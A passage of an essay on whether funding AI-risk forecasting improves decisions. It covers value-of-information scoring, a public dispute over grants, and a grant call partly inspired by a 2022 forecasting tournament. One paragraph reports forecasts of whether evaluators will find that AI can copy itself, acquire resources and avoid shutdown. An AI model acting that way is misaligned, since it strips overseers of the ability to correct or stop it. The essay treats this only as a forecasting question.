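| Chance of the higher forecast | 25% | 62.5% |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.156 |
| Value to the funder | $0.5 million | Nothing |

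Team B is more accurate, but it will never give a probability above 50%, so the funder will decline the project whatever Team B says. Team A will say 60% a quarter of the time, and at 60% the project is worth $2 million more than it costs. Team A's forecast is therefore worth $0.5 million on average, which is the most the funder should pay for it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A government that would restrict AI at any risk above 0.1% would act on either figure, but if its threshold were 1%, its decision would depend on which figure it accepted.

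Few decision-makers have such a clear threshold, and a published forecast can inform thousands of decisions at once. It may be worthless to most readers and still valuable overall, because a few were close to changing their minds. This is a reasonable argument for paying for public forecasts, but it also makes their value very hard to measure.

### Choosing questions that would change minds

Forecasting researchers have put far more effort into improving answers than into choosing questions. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a systematic way to choose questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three skilled generalist forecasters. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate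 a lot, and gave their new estimate if each event happened. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how the probability of the final outcome depends on earlier events.

The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. One question resolves as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country have restricted people's lives in any of several ways. Examples are freezing assets for over a year in a way that affects at least 1% of the population, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

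Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimates of extinction. The researchers used the answers to score each question:

score = P(event) × D(event) + P(no event) × D(no event)

D measures how far the forecaster's estimate would move. If it moves from p to q,

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The researchers also divided each score by the maximum possible for the forecaster's starting estimate, which is the score of a question whose answer would settle the matter. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

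For example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and an event with a 20% chance of happening would raise that estimate to 30% if it occurred and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Finding out whether the event occurs is expected to remove about 14% of the forecaster's uncertainty. For an event that would raise the estimate to 90% but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the figure is about 0.5%, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn nothing from it.

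McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The best one, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response to them, was expected to remove 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question.

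The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, which don't choose questions for this purpose. It also depends on only eight people, who made some of their forecasts within a minute. They had to guess how they would react to events that hadn't happened, which people may do badly, judging by the institute's surveys on biological risk. The first questions from the interviews resolve in 2030, so no one can check before then whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

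The method also takes a lot of work. The researchers had to carry out more than 20 interviews and write 75 questions, and they recommend taking only one or two questions from each interview in future.

McCaslin and colleagues' "value of information" score measures how much someone's beliefs are expected to change, not how much a decision is expected to improve. By this measure, Team B's forecast would remove 29% of the funder's uncertainty and Team A's only 11%, although only Team A's could improve the funder's decision. A forecaster who wants to help a particular decision-maker should therefore also ask what probability would make that person act differently.

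### The argument over funding

The Forecasting Research Institute said at its founding that forecasting had yet to realise its potential as a decision-making tool. In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold argued that it still hadn't, and that effective altruist donors should stop funding it. His post, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, is the source of the rough estimate of nearly $100 million in grants. He agreed to correct the post after the Swift Centre objected that most of its income had come from clients.

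The critic thinks forecasting's supporters started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems to solve with it, as many people did with cryptocurrency. If forecasts were very useful, he argues, donors would mostly pay for answers to important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms, software and research. He accepts that a few speculative grants made sense, because one great success could have justified them all. But he says a donor who gives on that basis has to stop when the successes don't come. He suspects that the funding continues because forecasting is fun and has become part of effective altruist culture.

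He contrasts forecasting with campaigns that freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages, and with a malaria charity that he credits with saving about 200,000 lives. Few kinds of research could match those results. He also counts AI laws that "passed or almost passed" as tangible results, though nobody knows how much those laws reduce the risk from AI. He therefore holds forecasting to a higher standard than AI policy campaigns. Still, a law is at least an identifiable decision, and he says he knows of hardly any cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision.

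The institute's chief executive replied after declaring his interest. He shares many of the concerns and says the impact so far has been "far from the dream" he has long had for it. But he argues that much of the institute's influence is private. He says it has informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards more capable models need, advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at American and British agencies. As public evidence, he points to citations in the International AI Safety Report and other major reports, and to a funder's call for better tests of AI. He thinks the fair comparison is with organisations such as Epoch AI and think tanks, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure.

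The critic answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it. He offered to sign a confidentiality agreement so he could look at the private cases. He also asked the institute to estimate how much each decision was worth and how much more likely its forecasts had made it. Another reader objected that informing a policy isn't enough, because the policy may have been bad.

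Some people with experience of forecasting took positions in between. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, agreed that there had been more enthusiasm than the evidence justified, but thought it too early to say the money was wasted. He doubted that more research on precise calibration was worthwhile, because he knew of no important institution that would act differently on 65% than on 63%. For one grant, he talked to people about setting up a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost all of them saw good forecasts as a side effect of the process, which they valued more because it makes colleagues write down clear questions and find out where they disagree.

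In the LessWrong discussion of the post, Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, agreed that the record of crowd forecasts on well-defined questions "isn't great" and said he was more excited about work that introduces new ways of thinking. He runs a yearly survey in which hundreds of people forecast AI progress, but its purpose is to compare progress with expectations and find accurate forecasters, not to guide particular decisions. He was unsure how much impact the survey had had and thought repeating it was a borderline decision. Setting up the 2026 edition took him 18 hours and other people perhaps 20 to 60 more. At $100 an hour, that would cost less than $8,000, which even a small benefit could justify, but a grant of several million dollars needs a much stronger case.

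A new grant only has to be worth its own cost, whatever donors spent before, but the record shows where earlier money produced little. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* contains a guess that a well-funded tournament on AI progress would have no impact, partly because most questions in one round attracted few comments or none. In the 2026 discussion, someone who writes questions on Metaculus said the results tend not to change his views, since his questions usually get few forecasts. Donors could address this by paying skilled people to answer questions that a decision-maker has asked.

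### Checking the best public example

The call for better tests of AI is the easiest of the chief executive's examples to check. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published it in November 2023, offering grants of $300,000 to $3 million for tests of whether AI agents could do difficult real-world work.

Open Philanthropy cited the 2022 tournament in two footnotes. The first was about how little existing tests did to settle the debate over AI risk. The most worried third of participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 7.5%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Both groups expected almost the same scores by 2030 on two standard tests, about 87% on one and 89% on the other. The score forecasts proved too low, but they were useful to the funder because they showed that people who agreed about test scores could still differ 750-fold on the chance of extinction.

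A harder question did divide the groups in a follow-up project described in the second footnote. Participants estimated the chance that evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median estimate was 28.3% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics said such a finding would make them more worried. Open Philanthropy took this as preliminary evidence that more realistic tests could change people's minds.

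The link between the tournament and the call is documented, and the chief executive's claim that the tournament "partially inspired" the call is fair. Open Philanthropy also gave other reasons, including surprisingly fast progress and other researchers' criticism of existing tests, and its argument would still make sense without the two footnotes. Ezra Karger, who works at the institute, commented on a draft, so some of the institute's influence may have come through his advice.

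By July 2024, Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants through the call. How much of this to credit to the tournament depends on how much more good the grants did than the best other use of the money, and on how much the tournament raised the chance of the call. Nobody knows either number. Suppose the grants did 20% more good, an advantage worth $5 million. The tournament's share would be $250,000 if it raised the chance of the call by five percentage points, and $2.5 million if it raised the chance by 50 points. Only the people who decided to publish the call could say which is closer, and they might not know either.

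Some of the money went back into forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* records a $532,400 grant, from the same call, for contests between people and language models. In a smaller companion call, Coefficient Giving asked for expert forecasts of what AI would be able to do and named the tournament as an example of what it wanted. That call closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, some of it for a new panel of experts, according to Open Philanthropy's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*. This influence is also documented, but it consists of one forecasting project leading to others. It doesn't show that forecasts improved decisions about anything else.

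### Other claims of influence

The table grades the main claims. "Documented" means the decision-maker has published a record naming the forecast as a reason. "Self-reported" means the forecasters say they influenced a decision. "Conjectural" means influence is plausible but nobody has traced it to a particular decision.

| Claim | Grade | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tournament contributed to the call for tests | Documented | What the funder would have done without it |
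| Forecasts affected AI companies' safety policies | Self-reported | Drafts of a policy from before and after the forecast |
| Commissioned forecasts informed Coefficient Giving's grants | Self-reported | The grantmakers' ratings before and after |
| Advice informed American and British government work | Self-reported | An official's own account |
| Citations in the International AI Safety Report changed policy | Conjectural | A policy that gives the forecast as a reason |
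| Forecasts of AI timelines changed careers | Conjectural | A survey of people who changed jobs |

The claim about AI companies is plausible. A company deciding which safeguards to require would want to know how much each one reduces the risk, and the institute asked about this in its survey on biological risk. One participant in the discussion said that AI companies pay the institute for such forecasts. A paying client is stronger evidence of usefulness than a citation because the client has spent money on the work. However, companies also buy outside advice to look careful or to support a decision they have already made. The Swift Centre also says it has worked with leading AI companies, but it gives no details either.

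The institute has given presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office, the US government's centre for testing AI and the British science ministry. It also says that senior US security officials took an interest when its research suggested that AI would soon forecast as well as top human forecasters. But officials can take an interest in research without changing any decisions. The Swift Centre's claim that it is advising a British minister's team on a central part of its policy is more specific, but outsiders can't check it without knowing which policy. The US intelligence services paid for the tournament that made superforecasters famous, which shows that they were interested in forecasting but not that their analysts used the results.

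Anyone can check whether the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research for policymakers, cites a forecast. A citation shows that the report's writers found the forecast relevant. For the forecast to have changed a policy, an official must also have learned of it and acted differently as a result. Citations are most useful for finding people to interview about whether this happened.

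The chief executive says that forecasts of AI timelines have had major effects on people's careers, and mentions that 80,000 Hours uses them in its advice. Some people have surely changed their plans, but whether a forecast should change someone's plans depends on the choice they face. For example, a student might choose between starting work now and spending four years on a doctorate that would make every later year twice as productive. If the work can make a difference for another T years, starting now gives T years' worth of work and the doctorate gives 2 × (T − 4), so the doctorate is better only if T is more than eight. The student should therefore change plans if a forecast lowers their estimate of T from ten years to six, but not if it lowers it from 20 to 12.

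A student considering a doctorate might expect their work to be useful only until an automated coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision of his forecast would have helped that student little, because his old and new dates were both far too soon for them to finish the degree. The revision would matter much more to someone choosing between a two-year project and a six-month one.

### Influence can also do harm

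Open Philanthropy accepted that better tests could help developers build dangerous AI sooner, but judged that the benefits were greater. A critic later pointed out that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing AI agents. One of these grants gave Princeton University about $1 million. Anyone who thinks such work makes AI more dangerous has reason to see the tournament's influence on the call as partly harmful.

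One reader had a similar worry about AI companies' safety policies, and suspected that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had weakened them. The institute's chief executive replied that its work for companies was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists have largely agreed. That answers part of the objection, but both groups overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that the advice was good.

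Forecasts can also damage the reputation of people who rely on them. *Forecasting is Way Overrated* expects *AI 2027* to make AI safety advocates look like the boy who cried wolf. It gives the example of June 2027, by which time most of the leading company's human staff in the scenario can no longer contribute anything useful. Lifland is worried about this too, though he doesn't know how serious it will be. He guesses that if this happens in 2030 instead, many people will still give the group some credit, and he has been pleasantly surprised by how readers have compared the scenario with reality so far. But he acknowledges that progress was fairly close to the scenario when they made those comparisons, so their reactions don't show how people would respond to a big miss.

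A forecast may shift funding in the wrong direction, so an evaluator has to judge the funding decision separately from the forecast's influence on it. One participant in the funding dispute thought that sceptical research on how soon cultured meat would be cheap had plausibly led to a better use of millions of dollars, because donors could support cage-free campaigns instead. Another doubted that the research had shifted opinion in the right direction.

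### Changes in funding

Readers of the post reported that Coefficient Giving had recently closed its Forecasting Fund. One of them said the fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025. The critic welcomed the closure but still expected Coefficient Giving to grant at least $5 million for forecasting in 2026 or 2027. If forecasting projects now have to compete with other work on the same problem, grantmakers will have more reason to ask what each forecast is for. But the closure doesn't show that the funder found the earlier grants useless, because funders reorganise programmes for many reasons.

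Coefficient Giving has continued to pay for measurement. It introduced its later funding call by saying that evaluations of AI capabilities were not on track to play their expected role. The call covers more tests of dangerous abilities, better evaluation methods and access for outside evaluators. A forecaster could use value-of-information analysis here to show which test result would change a safety decision.

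Commercial prediction markets could replace some philanthropic funding, but probably not for the questions that matter most in AI safety. The critic himself points out that few people want to tie up their money for years in a bet on a distant event. The institute's chief executive adds that markets are poor at estimating low probabilities and the effects of a policy. Grants or paying clients will probably still be needed to fund work on such questions and to gather evidence that the answers are useful.

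### How to test usefulness fairly

A fair test of whether forecasts change decisions would start before anyone sees a forecast. Suppose a grantmaker is considering several hundred grants and writes down a provisional decision, a confidence level and the main reason for each. Half of the grants are then randomly selected to receive a forecast, and the grantmaker makes a final decision on all of them. Recording the first decision stops people from claiming afterwards that the forecast was crucial, or that they would have done the same anyway.

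The test needs a comparison group because people also change their minds without a forecast. If they change their minds on 2% of grants without a forecast and 10% with one, the test would need about 140 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations make that many similar decisions in a year, so several would have to take part.

A third group of grantmakers could show which part of forecasting helps. They would write forecasting questions and discuss their disagreements but never see a forecast. If they changed their decisions as often and as well as the group with forecasts, the grantmaker at Founders Pledge would be right that the process matters more than the numbers. A fourth group could test the critic's view that asking three smart people works better than asking a crowd.

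A changed decision may be no better than the original, so outside assessors should judge the results a year or two later without knowing who had received a forecast. They should also count the cost of the forecasts. If forecasts cost $5,000 each and one in 12 changes a grant, the funder spends $60,000 on forecasts for each grant changed. That would be well worth spending to move $1 million from a poor project to a good one, but not to change a $50,000 grant.

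An economist involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects researchers' forecasts of experimental results, is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. She already uses forecasts to decide how many participants her experiments need, and this may be the easiest kind of influence to trace. In the laboratory trial of novices, for example, the researchers assumed an effect that requires roughly 70 people in each group to detect, close to the number they recruited. The smaller effect that the superforecasters predicted would have required about 260. If the researchers had seen that forecast when they planned the trial, they could have recruited more people, chosen an easier main task or accepted in advance that the result might be inconclusive.

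Nobody can randomise a decision that an AI company or a government makes only once, but an outside assessor could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the drafts from before and after the forecast, and interview the people involved separately, including anyone who opposed the decision. Without naming the client, the assessor could publish a short verdict on whether the forecast changed the decision, and whether for the better. Two or three such assessments would answer the critics better than a longer list of citations. The institute has shown its private cases to its funders, but they chose to pay for the work and may want to believe that it succeeded. Its chief executive has promised a fuller public account of its impact.
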